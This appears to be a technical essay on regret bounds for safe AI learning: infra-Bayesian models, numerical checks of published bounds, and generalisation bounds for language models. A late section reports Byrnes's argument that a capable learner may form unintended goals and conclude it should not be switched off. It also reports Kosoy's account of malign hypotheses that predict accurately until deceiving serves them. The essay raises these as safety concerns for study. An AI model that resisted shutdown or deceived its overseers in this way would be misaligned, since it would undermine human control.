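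The bound improves to one that grows like ln N if the hypotheses are clearly separated. Separation means that whenever a false hypothesis would lead the agent to choose a worse option, the outcomes it allows for that option differ by at least some minimum amount from those the true hypothesis allows. Kosoy also proves lower bounds showing that any bound of this kind must depend on D_Z, R and S.

A more troubling lower bound concerns the type of hypothesis. Her theorem needs hypotheses that are equations, such as "the average number of trips is 6,000", but many safety assumptions are inequalities, such as "at most 1% of requests are fraudulent". She proves that for a family of problems that amounts to inequalities in the limit, robust regret over N rounds must grow at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the number of dimensions needed to describe the options. With 21 dimensions, this is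 N^0.9. At that rate the agent still learns, but halving its average regret per round takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, which is far too slow to be useful.

Kosoy lists several things the thesis leaves out. The bound limits expected regret, not the probability of a very bad run. The algorithm has to know the number of rounds in advance, and the thesis doesn't examine how much computation it needs. Because the thesis is about bandits, it also doesn't cover irreversible mistakes.

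### Games that last many steps

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to decisions with several steps. In one of their examples, a household robot can describe its own movements and the objects around it fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe people only by a set of possible behaviours, partly because they react to what the robot did before.

Their algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, keeps an estimate of how the environment will respond to each decision. It then considers the hypotheses that would be hard to distinguish from this estimate, and chooses at random with probabilities that keep the worst regret among them as low as possible. Other hypotheses matter less because the data will soon show whether they are wrong. The regret that remains for a given degree of similarity ε is called the decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε). The paper proves that over T rounds

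Reg ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total error of the estimates, α limits how far they overstate the reward, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good enough estimates exist, the average regret falls to zero like a negative power of T. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve that rate.

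The estimates come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds whenever they conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep contradicting it, its bettor gets steadily richer. No bettor can have more than the total wealth, so the odds must eventually stop contradicting true hypotheses. With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this keeps β below about 19.

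Incomplete models require a second safeguard. Suppose the hypothesis is that an option's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is actually 0.8. A market that keeps predicting 0.9 is too optimistic, but it never contradicts the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overstates the reward.

For the cell construction, the most relevant result concerns finite games played in episodes. The agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the opponent picks the probabilities of the next state and reward from an allowed set. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, total robust regret over T episodes grows like

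H · √(S³AT),

again without constants and logarithms. The paper assumes that rewards are scaled so that, roughly, an episode can't be worth more than 1. The allowed sets may be defined by inequalities here, although the bound now grows with the numbers of states and actions.

The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so the new one is better in the long run, but it depends more heavily on the number of states. After adjusting for the scaling of rewards, the new bound is smaller only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 50 million for ten states and five actions.

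If the states are cells, a better guarantee also requires more experience. For a given average regret, the number of episodes in the bound grows with the cube of the number of states. Using 100 cells instead of 20 raises the guaranteed value of opening the valve from 0.5 to 0.9 but multiplies the number of episodes by 125.

Appel and Kosoy don't address computational efficiency. It is an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in these games. One exists for the case where the agent can see the opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural because the opponent stands for the part of the world that nobody has modelled. The games also reset after each episode, so the theorem doesn't cover one-life learning.

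### Accepting a permanent error

A more conventional approach keeps complete hypotheses and accepts that they are all slightly wrong. The resulting guarantees are called agnostic bounds and have the form

Reg(T) ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + d · T,

where d is the distance between the real environment and the nearest hypothesis. The second term never fades. If d is 0.01, the agent may lose 10,000 units of reward over a million steps, and its average loss may stay at 0.01 however long it learns.

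According to Appel and Kosoy, the hypothesis typically has to be a good approximation everywhere, but realistic approximations tend to fail in particular regions. Suppose a delivery robot's map of a city is accurate except for one bridge that no longer exists. The worst error on the map determines d, so the bound may be useless for the whole city. An incomplete model can leave the bridge unspecified and stay exact about everything else. The robot then plans for the possibility that the bridge is gone and keeps its guarantee on every other route.

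The two approaches are closely related, as Kosoy has shown. She turns a hypothesis M into an incomplete model in which the opponent may pick any environment M′, but must pay the agent a compensation equal to the distance between M and M′. The guaranteed value becomes

min [EU(π, M′) + d(M, M′)] over all environments M′.

Learning these models with low robust regret gives an agnostic bound for the original hypotheses. We can use the same construction to require that an agent do at least as well as some fixed policy in every environment. The compensation for M′ is then 1 minus what that policy would earn in M′.

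### A working program

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles only problems without states, such as bandits. It stores a finite list of possibilities, each with its own probabilities, and scores each policy by the lowest value it has under any of them. It then chooses the policy with the highest score.

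Updating such a list is harder than it looks. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow in unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and the agent wins $90 if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent is told so and can bet on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees an expected payoff of $60, because 60 of the 90 balls win. Planning to bet on red guarantees only $30, because there may be no yellow balls.

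Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it deletes the yellow balls from every possible urn, the chance of red is at least a third, while the chance of black may be zero, so it bets on red and abandons the better plan. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by attaching an offset to each possible urn, equal to what the yellow balls in it were worth before the draw. For example, an urn without black balls has 60 yellow ones, so its offset is $60. With the offsets included, betting on black is worth $60 in every possible urn, while betting on red may be worth only $30, so the agent keeps to its plan.

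Aryal and colleagues first tested their agent on four two-armed bandits, with ordinary probabilities for everything, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They then gave it two slot machines whose payout rates could change at every step, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees a rate of at least 40%.

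The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per pull relative to the better machine, which happens when the first machine pays out 70% of the time and the second 40%. A Bayesian agent convinced that the first machine is better can lose 0.5. The test favours the infra-Bayesian agent, because each Bayesian agent in it was certain of one extreme combination of rates. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

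Another test is more informative because it accounts for the reward an agent gives up by being cautious. One machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, each pull of the better-paying machine also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, which may be right or badly wrong, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one.

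| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times that of the Bayesian with the right prior. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse machine on 99 of 100 pulls. The agent learns which machine pays more and then avoids it because that machine might be dangerous.

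The figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous machine. At that rate, avoiding the higher-reward machine raises the average reward only if more than 4% of worlds are risky. The test also has no trap in the strict sense, since the agent can continue as before after a catastrophe.

The last test is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box or both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The agent took one box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is optimal. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that the agent's decision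 rule can handle an environment that responds to its policy, but not that the agent could discover such an environment by itself.

The paper states that the program works only with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and that its regret still grows in proportion to time. It leaves problems with several steps and the use of neural networks for later work.

### How much a true model can guarantee

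Loosening an incomplete model enough will always make it true. The loosest model, "anything may happen", is true of every environment. Under this model, every policy has the same guaranteed value, the lowest possible, and therefore zero robust regret. Even a robust regret bound of zero is worthless for such a model.

If one incomplete model contains both versions of the two-button panel, tossing a coin guarantees a value of one half, and no other policy guarantees more. An agent that tosses a coin therefore has zero robust regret, yet it goes to hell half the time. Somebody still needs to know where the traps are, even when the agent uses an incomplete model.

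For any environment M in the set Φ, the agent's ordinary regret can be split into two parts:

EU(π*, M) − EU(π, M) ≤ [EU(π*, M) − the best guaranteed value for Φ] + Reg(π, Φ).

The part in square brackets is the loss that comes from leaving some of the environment unspecified. The theorems of Kosoy and of Appel and Kosoy show only that the last term shrinks with experience. With 100 cells, the guarantee allows an agent operating the valves to fall 0.1 short of what was attainable, however much experience it has.

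The permanent loss resembles the d·T term of an agnostic bound, but it has an advantage for a safety case. Calculating d requires knowing the real environment, while the best guaranteed value depends only on the model. If engineers have good reason to believe the model, they can in principle calculate this value before deployment. They need a tighter model if the value is too low. If it is high, low robust regret means good performance in every environment the model allows.

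Incomplete models also suit the evidence that engineers have. A long record can support the claim that a pump fails on fewer than 0.2% of days, but no record can establish that it fails on exactly 0.1%. A slightly tighter model can make a large difference. If the infra-Bayesian agent in the slot-machine test had known that at most 2% of worlds were risky, the better-paying machine would have had the higher guaranteed value, and the agent would have had no reason to avoid it.

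The reply to the finiteness objection therefore succeeds in principle, because an infinite world that no agent can fully describe may still satisfy a finite model, and there are theorems about learning such models. Whether the guarantee is useful depends on the task. For pumps and traffic lights, engineers may well find a model that is true and specific enough to give a useful guarantee. For an agent that takes instructions from strangers on the internet, a true model has to allow for almost any request, so the policy with the best guarantee may be to refuse every request.

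## The size of the bounds when realistic numbers are put in

Critics say regret bounds for realistic environments stay vacuous for longer than any agent will run. Anyone can check this by putting numbers into the formulas, starting with Kosoy's 2019 bound for an agent that can hand decisions to an advisor. The figures below are original calculations from published formulas unless a source is named.

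### The bound for an agent with an advisor

With h for the horizon, 1/(1−γ), Kosoy's Corollary 1 becomes

Reg ≤ C · (B/h)^(1/4), where B = N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1).

As before, N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of actions, ε is the advisor's minimum chance of taking a long-term optimal action, and τ is the loss from recoverable mistakes. If the unspecified constant C is 1, the bound falls below 1 at a horizon of B steps and reaches 0.1 at 10,000B steps.

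| | Small example | Larger example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses, N | 2 | 1,000 |
| Actions, A | 2 | 10 |
| Advisor's minimum, ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Price of mistakes, τ | 10 | 100 |
| Calculation of B | 64 × 0.693 × 12 × 11 | 10¹⁸ × 6.91 × 110 × 101 |
| Horizon at which the bound falls below 1 | about 5,900 | about 8 × 10²² |
| Horizon at which it reaches 0.1 | about 59 million | about 8 × 10²⁶ |

An agent that acts once a second takes almost two years to complete 59 million steps, which is slow for a choice between two hypotheses but possible. In the larger example, an agent taking a million steps per second would need about 2.4 billion years before the bound ruled out anything.

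A thousand hypotheses is also a small number. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts produce about a million hypotheses, which raises the threshold to 2 × 10⁴¹ steps if the other values in the larger example stay the same. Each additional unknown fact multiplies the threshold by at least 64.

The horizon grows with the fourth power of the missing constant C, so if C is 10, every horizon in the table is 10,000 times longer. The bound comes from adding four terms, and with Kosoy's settings three of them are about equally large. If each has a weight of 1, C is about 3 and the horizons are about 81 times longer.

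The second half of the corollary limits how often the agent asks for help. In the small example, with a horizon of 59 million steps, the agent has at most a 20% chance of asking more than about 12,000 questions, or one every 4,800 steps. In the larger example, with a horizon of 8 × 10²⁶ steps, the corresponding number is 240 trillion, more than any human advisor could answer.

### UCRL2 and a million states

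Kosoy's bound depends on the number of hypotheses, but most bounds for MDPs depend on the number of states. A standard example is the bound for UCRL2, an algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed for an agent without an advisor. It extends the optimism of UCB from slot machines to environments with many states:

1. For every action in every state, estimate the average reward and the probability of each next state.
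2. Consider all MDPs that fit these estimates within a margin of error, which is wide for actions the agent has rarely tried.
3. Find the one that promises the highest average reward, and adopt a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
4. Follow this policy until the agent has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Then return to step 1.

The bound also depends on the diameter D. For each pair of states, one works out how many steps the fastest policy needs on average to get from one to the other, and D is the largest of these numbers. A trap makes D infinite, so the theorem covers only environments without traps. With probability at least 1−δ, the total regret after T steps is at most

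34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is vacuous as long as it exceeds T. It falls below T when

T > 34² · D² · S² · A · ln(T/δ).

For a million states, 10 actions, a diameter of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1,156 × 10¹⁹ × ln(T/δ). The two sides are equal at a threshold of about 7 × 10²³ steps, where the logarithm is about 58. A simpler formula from Jaksch and colleagues, which has T on only one side, gives a threshold of 1.4 × 10²⁴ steps.

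An agent acting once a second takes about 32 million steps a year. A million copies that pooled their experience would take about 3 × 10¹³ steps a year and would need about 21 billion years to reach the threshold. Even for a world with ten states, two actions and a diameter of 10, the threshold is about 530 million steps.

### Six objects make a million states

Just six objects that can each be in ten conditions have a million joint states. In general, n objects with m conditions each have mⁿ. A seventh object multiplies the number of states by ten and the number of steps that UCRL2's guarantee needs by at least 100. Thirty objects have 10³⁰ joint states, and the guarantee then needs around 10⁷² steps.

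A better algorithm could reduce these numbers, but there is a limit. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an environment with S states, A actions and diameter D in which its expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided that T is at least DSA and the other quantities aren't too small. Any algorithm therefore needs at least about 22 billion steps to keep the average loss to 1% per step in every environment with a million states, 10 actions and a diameter of 1,000. UCRL2's guarantee requires 8 × 10²⁷ steps, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

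With 30 objects, however, the lower limit itself rises to about 2 × 10³⁴ steps. No algorithm or proof can get below this for the class of all such environments. Getting below it requires a smaller class, which means assuming something about how the objects behave.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A common reply is that these bounds describe the worst environment in a class, while most environments are much easier. This is true of Kosoy's two-state example, in which the agent asks one question and then acts perfectly. Her formula gives B = 133 for it, since τ is zero and ε can be close to 1. The bound therefore falls to 0.1 only at a horizon of 1.3 million steps, although the agent's actual regret is zero.

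Part of the excess comes from requiring a separate guarantee for every hypothesis. Kosoy first bounds the average regret over all hypotheses and then multiplies by N, because in the worst case all the regret could come from a single hypothesis. Without that multiplication, N⁶ becomes N², and the threshold in the larger example drops from 8 × 10²² to 8 × 10¹⁰ steps. An agent taking 1,000 steps per second would reach that in about two and a half years. But the average is only relevant to someone who considers the 1,000 hypotheses equally likely.

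The best evidence about typical cases comes from video games. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed complete tables of states and rewards for 155 environments that researchers commonly use to test learning algorithms, including 67 based on Atari games. All are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In the worst case, an algorithm in such an environment has to try about half of all possible sequences of actions. If a game lasts 100 steps and offers three actions at each, that takes about 3 × 10⁴⁹ steps in total. Yet PPO, a popular algorithm for training neural networks by reward, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of the 155 environments.

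The paper also compared PPO's results with earlier bounds that take account of the particular environment. These bounds were poor predictors of where PPO succeeds. A much simpler property predicted it better. An environment has this property if it is optimal to always choose the action that would collect the most reward if the agent played at random for the rest of the game. PPO succeeded in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the other 51.

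Laidlaw and colleagues generalise this into the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps an agent must plan ahead before random play is good enough to estimate the value of the remaining steps. They prove a bound that grows exponentially with the effective horizon instead of the full length of the game. The effective horizon is much shorter than the full game in most of the 155 environments, and the new bound tracks PPO's performance more closely than the earlier ones.

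A vacuous worst-case bound is weak evidence that learning will fail, and a theory that uses the right structure can give informative numbers. But PPO's success depends on being able to lose a game as often as necessary, and it still failed to find an optimal policy within the limit in 60 of the environments. Computing the effective horizon also required a complete table of each environment, in some cases with tens of millions of states, and nobody has such a table for the world in which a deployed agent acts.

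### Better exponents

Defenders also argue that theorists should care about how a bound grows and not about its constants, and the larger example supports them. Making C ten times smaller reduces the threshold from 8 × 10²² to 8 × 10¹⁸ steps. If the regret fell with the square root of the horizon instead of the fourth root, with the same multiplier, the threshold would be about 3 × 10¹¹ steps. Kosoy expected that other kinds of bounds were possible for her setting, for instance in terms of the numbers of states and actions, and left them for later work.

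Theorists have already tightened regret bounds for environments without traps. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a bound of order √(DΓSAT) for a variant of UCRL2, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) replaces DΓ with the span of the bias, which measures how much more total reward an optimal agent can collect by starting in the best state instead of the worst. The span is at most D. The paper's algorithm is the first to achieve the best possible order of regret growth with manageable computation, and it does so without being given the span in advance.

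| Bound | Steps needed, up to constants and logarithms | Million-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Jaksch and colleagues | D²S²A | 10¹⁹ |
| Fruit and colleagues, with Γ = 10 | DΓSA | 10¹¹ |
| Boone and Zhang, with a span of 1,000 | span · SA | 10¹⁰ |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, which would multiply the UCRL2 figure by about 67,000. Over 14 years, researchers have reduced the leading term by a factor of a billion without adding assumptions about the environment. An agent in a fast simulator could take 10¹⁰ steps, but with 30 objects there are too many states for any of the three bounds to be useful even after that many steps.

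A good exponent in a regret bound also takes time to have an effect. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes three phases in the bound on UCRL's expected regret, which grows linearly with time at first, then like √T, and finally like ln T. If an agent's whole deployment falls within the first phase, the later rates don't apply to it.

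### Describing the world by its parts

The more fundamental reply is that nobody should describe the world as a single list of states. Suppose there are 30 objects that never affect one another, each can be in ten conditions, and the agent acts on each separately. A table of all joint states has 10³⁰ rows, but 30 separate tables have only 300 rows in total. If each object has ten actions and a diameter of 10, an agent could run UCRL2 on every object at once, and the guarantee would stop being vacuous after about 3 billion steps instead of 10⁷².

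Objects in the real world do affect one another, so the agent needs a richer way to combine descriptions of parts. AIXI uses computer programs as hypotheses. These can express almost any structure, but they may run for an enormous time or never stop, and Kosoy reports that simply limiting their running time doesn't work well. She is looking for what she calls a frugal language, which could express sophisticated models of the world while keeping the computation needed to learn and plan with them manageable.

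She lists three candidates:

- Compositional polytope-MDPs build large environments from small ones with two operations. One puts parts that don't interact side by side, and the other arranges processes by time scale. An agent can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.
- String machines build automata, which are simple computing devices, out of diagrams. A designer can restrict the diagrams to keep them manageable.
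- Infra-Bayesian logic combines logic with incomplete models. Technical difficulties have so far prevented a full definition of its higher-order version.

Kosoy presents all three as starting points and thinks the right answer may combine several. The polynomial running time for the first is for planning when the agent already has a description of the environment. An agent that must learn the description also needs a regret bound. A bound that grew with the length of a frugal description could be small for a world of 30 objects, but nobody has yet proved one for a language rich enough to describe a realistic task.

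### A precedent from neural networks

Generalisation bounds, from another part of learning theory, have already gone from vacuous to useful. They limit how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data, provided that both come from the same source. The classical bounds grow with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and for large networks they often allow an error rate above 100%.

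According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. By 2024, Lotfi and colleagues had obtained one for a version of LLaMA2, a large language model, with its parameters rounded to two bits each. This bound applies to the rounded model, which may behave differently from the original.

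Most of this progress came from measuring the length of a model's shortest description instead of counting its parameters. A model with a short description can't have memorised a large training set, so if it does well there, it has probably learned something general. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the choice of a prompt, the text that instructs a language model. With V possible word pieces, there are V^L prompts of length L, a number that grows exponentially, as the number of joint states does. The paper gives plausible prompts a higher probability in advance so that the bound doesn't treat all prompts alike.

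The newest bounds cover larger models and harder tasks. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound, in bits, on a model's error in predicting the next piece of text.

| Model | Random guessing | Measured error | Bound, 32,000 calibration samples | Bound, 200,000 calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.6 | 7.4 | 20.1 (vacuous) | 14.8 |
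| Gemma-2B | 18.0 | 6.4 | 15.4 | 13.6 |

The bounds are only slightly better than guessing for GPT-2 Small, and both are about twice the measured error. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come much closer to the measured performance. They study language models trained by reward on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Leaving out smaller terms, their guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus

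√(0.35 × bits in the description of the training changes / number of training problems).

With 456,285 mathematics problems, a change that takes 7,000 bits to describe would reduce the guarantee by about 7 percentage points. A change to a million parameters at 16 bits each would reduce it by about 350 points, leaving no guarantee.

The researchers therefore first trained a large set of changes, then taught a second copy of the model to imitate the result with far fewer adjustable numbers, and rounded those numbers to five possible values. On average, the final changes were 14,796 times more compressible, and the second copy kept 84–97% of the first one's performance. For a model with four billion parameters, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the untrained model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the measured accuracy, across four kinds of task.

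The language-model bounds are a precedent for replacing a count of possibilities with the length of a description, but they concern an easier problem. Their data come from a fixed source, and one answer doesn't affect the next question. A regret bound has to cover an agent whose actions affect what it sees next, and it includes the agent's losses while it learns. The language-model bounds also start from measured performance, whereas one can calculate Kosoy's bound before the agent acts.

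Zhu and colleagues bound expected reward, and their database task lets the model run trial queries for up to five turns. Since no model can exceed 100%, a guaranteed accuracy of 70% means the model falls at most 30 percentage points short of a perfect one. This guarantee limits regret after training, but only on problems from the same source. Their theorem doesn't cover environments that change between training and deployment, such as live online tools.

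When fresh problems with known answers are available, an ordinary test gives a tighter guarantee than the bounds do. A test on 4,096 such problems shows with 95% confidence that a model's true average accuracy is at most about 2 percentage points below its score, however many parameters the model has. Neither method helps with mistakes that can't appear in the data because they are too harmful to allow even once.

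### What a vacuous bound can teach

A vacuous bound that tends to zero still proves that learning is possible in principle, as Kosoy's theorem does for some environments with traps. Its formula also suggests where a designer should look for improvements, though the suggestion may be wrong if the proof is crude. In the larger example, halving the number of hypotheses shortens the required horizon by a factor of about 70, while doubling the advisor's ε shortens it by less than half. This seems to favour ruling out hypotheses over finding a better advisor, but most of the dependence on the number of hypotheses comes from one crude step in the proof. Only a lower bound, such as the one Jaksch and colleagues prove for the number of states, shows that a difficulty is inherent in the problem. Because upper bounds can be loose, an algorithm with a smaller one isn't necessarily better.

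Certifying a system requires a bound far below 1. Limiting the risk of an accident to one in a million, for example, requires a bound of 0.0000005, as noted earlier. With the small example's values and C equal to 1, Kosoy's bound reaches that level only at a horizon of about 9 × 10²⁸ steps.

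## Theory and experiments on neural networks

The regret proofs described so far don't apply directly to a neural network trained by gradient descent, which only adjusts the network's numerical weights in small steps that reduce the error. Kosoy still believes that successful networks satisfy regret bounds of the same kind. Byrnes doubts that anyone can prove this for a highly capable network without first solving a harder problem.

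### A prior that nobody has identified

Kosoy claimed in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* that any reasonable algorithm for reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, must have Bayesian regret that vanishes as the horizon grows, for some natural prior. She added that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, also satisfies such bounds, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret falls.

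Bayesian regret is the average regret over a class of environments, weighted by the prior probability ζ(M) of each:

BReg(π) = sum of ζ(M) · Reg(π, M) over all M in the class.

Regret is never negative, so the regret in any single environment M is at most BReg(π)/ζ(M), the Bayesian regret divided by the prior probability of M. If that probability is one in a million, the Bayesian regret must be at most 0.00000001 to guarantee a normalised regret of 0.01 in M. A low Bayesian regret can therefore give no useful guarantee for the environment the agent is actually in.

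Without the word "natural", the claim would be trivial, because an agent that always presses button A has zero Bayesian regret under a prior that is certain A leads to heaven. Kosoy says that an algorithm without such a regret bound doesn't deserve to be called "reasonable", so evidence could refute only the part of the claim about deep reinforcement learning.

To refute it, someone would need a specific prior and rate. They could then draw environments from the prior, run the network for longer and longer, and check whether its average regret falls at that rate. If it didn't, a defender could still propose a different prior.

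Slow learning alone wouldn't refute the claim, because the claim is about a limit. The combination lock with ten keys and a code of 11 presses has 100 billion possible codes. A learner that presses keys at random until the lock opens, then repeats the code that worked, needs about 100 billion episodes on average to open it, but its normalised regret still tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. So even if Kosoy is right about deep reinforcement learning, we would still know very little about a system that runs for a year.

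The two-button panel limits the claim further. Without outside help, every algorithm's Bayesian regret is at least the prior probability of the less likely version of the panel. A prior under which regret vanishes must therefore assign almost no probability to at least one version, and the same is true for any pair of environments that differ only in where a hidden trap lies. If Kosoy's natural prior exists, it describes worlds in which a network can learn by trial and error, so we couldn't use it to predict what the network does near a trap.

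A few clues suggest what the prior might look like, though none yet gives a rate. Kosoy cites a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that three-layer networks learning from a fixed set of data can learn everything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth units can express. She also finds it plausible that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, already learn with the frugal prior she is looking for. Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO did best in video games where random play reveals which action is good, so a prior that suited PPO would favour such games.

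### Byrnes's objection

In 2021, Byrnes objected in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that the most capable learning algorithms will probably pursue goals of their own while they learn, and that those goals may be wrong. The problem of making a system's own goals match the objective it is trained on is called inner alignment. Byrnes argued that if a class of algorithms has this problem, attempts to prove a regret bound for it will fail until someone addresses the problem directly.

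Byrnes distinguishes two ways a planner with an unintended goal could arise. Gradient descent might produce a planner inside a large network that nobody designed to contain one, and the planner might aim at something that was only correlated with a good score in training. He calls this a mesa-optimizer. Alternatively, programmers might build the planner deliberately but let it learn its model of the world from data. They would then have to define its goals in terms of that model, whose concepts come without labels, using imperfect methods to connect the intended goal to the right concepts. Byrnes calls this a steered optimizer and thinks human brains work in a similar way.

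Byrnes thinks an algorithm that only updates a list of probabilities would never become capable enough, though it might avoid the problem because it doesn't seem to have goals. In Kosoy's Hippocratic proposal, for example, the AI has to predict the outcome of a person's next action better than the person can. If the person is a researcher about to type an original idea, the AI must already have come up with the idea and worked through its consequences.

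Byrnes compares having ideas to playing a video game. At each moment many thoughts are possible, each leads to others, and you often can't tell until later whether a line of thought was worth following. He believes the only reliable way to get good at this is trial and error. The AI would therefore have to learn which thoughts to think, as a game-playing program learns which moves to make. To help someone invent a better microscope, for instance, it might decide to study an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, which means setting itself a subgoal and making a plan. A system that plans its own learning might also work out that it will learn more if nobody can switch it off.

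Existing regret proofs use standard statistics and never cover an AI that resists being switched off. If a type of advanced AI performs badly unless it has a feature that keeps its goals stable as its concepts change, a regret bound can hold only for versions with that feature. The proof then has to account for the feature and why it is needed. Byrnes expects that capable algorithms will either have no provable regret bounds or have proofs that cover such failures at length.

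### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy answered that her framework does include inner misalignment, as malign hypotheses in the prior. Such a hypothesis might describe the world as the work of another agent, who makes accurate predictions until a false one would serve its purposes. As long as the malign hypothesis gives the same predictions as the true one, data can't lower its probability relative to the true one. If the true hypothesis starts out only 99 times as probable, an agent that samples from these two hypotheses acts on the malign one 1% of the time, no matter how long it has been learning.

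She also denied that a proof has to list every way things can go wrong. A cryptographic proof covers every attack that its assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has thought of. In her own work, she uses the failures that worry Byrnes to check whether a model's assumptions implicitly exclude a problem.

She agreed with him that an AI needs to learn how to think, and said that she was trying to formalise this. Her model, which she now calls a metacognitive agent, gives the agent an internal channel through which it can run any program and observe the output. The agent can then learn about computations by experiment, much as it learns about the world.

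Despite this agreement, Kosoy and Byrnes disagree about danger. Kosoy treats it as a reasonable approximation that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. Byrnes is concerned that learning to think well itself produces a system that resists its operators. Whether Kosoy's approximation is acceptable depends on how well the internal channel is isolated from the outside world, and on whether the "programs" include plans for acting in that world. AISI lists formalising an agent with this kind of internal channel, and proving a performance bound for it, among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

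Byrnes is right that a valid proof must exclude a learner that incurs high regret by pursuing the wrong goal. The proof needs a condition on the algorithm that rules such learners out, but it doesn't have to mention goals. Mathematicians have found suitable conditions for proofs in cryptography, but nobody has found them for large networks trained by gradient descent. Kosoy concedes that little can be proved even about deep Q-learning, because researchers understand deep learning so poorly.

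### Networks that are themselves learning algorithms

Theorists have made more progress on the narrower question of how much regret a trained transformer has when it learns a new task without any change to its weights. Regret applies here because the trained network is itself a learning algorithm. It reads a record of earlier actions and rewards, known as its context, and uses this record to choose the next action.

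A regret bound can support a claim about the safety of a neural network that plays a slot-machine problem only if three conditions hold. Some setting of the network's weights must give low regret, training must find such a setting, and the regret must stay low on machines unlike those in the training data. Evidence for one condition is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

One training method is the decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, which Lee and colleagues proposed in a separate paper of 2023. It works as follows for a bandit problem:

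1. Draw a bandit at random from some distribution of bandits.
2. Record a series of pulls and payouts. Any rule can choose the pulls, even coin tosses.
3. Look up which machine is really the best, and attach that answer to the record as a label.
4. Repeat this many times, and train the network to predict the label from the record.

The training produces exploration even though no one shows the network how to explore. Suppose that machine A is the best in 70% of the training bandits that could have produced a certain record. The record doesn't distinguish these bandits, so the network's best prediction is a 70% chance that A is the best machine. When the network later chooses actions, it picks each machine with the probability it predicts, so after that record it pulls A 70% of the time. This is Thompson sampling, the original form of posterior sampling for bandits, which has good regret bounds.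 *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the network as implicitly forming probabilities over tasks, drawing one task, and following the best policy for it.

Another method, algorithm distillation, trains the network to imitate an existing learning algorithm from complete records of its runs. If that algorithm performs badly, the network will too.

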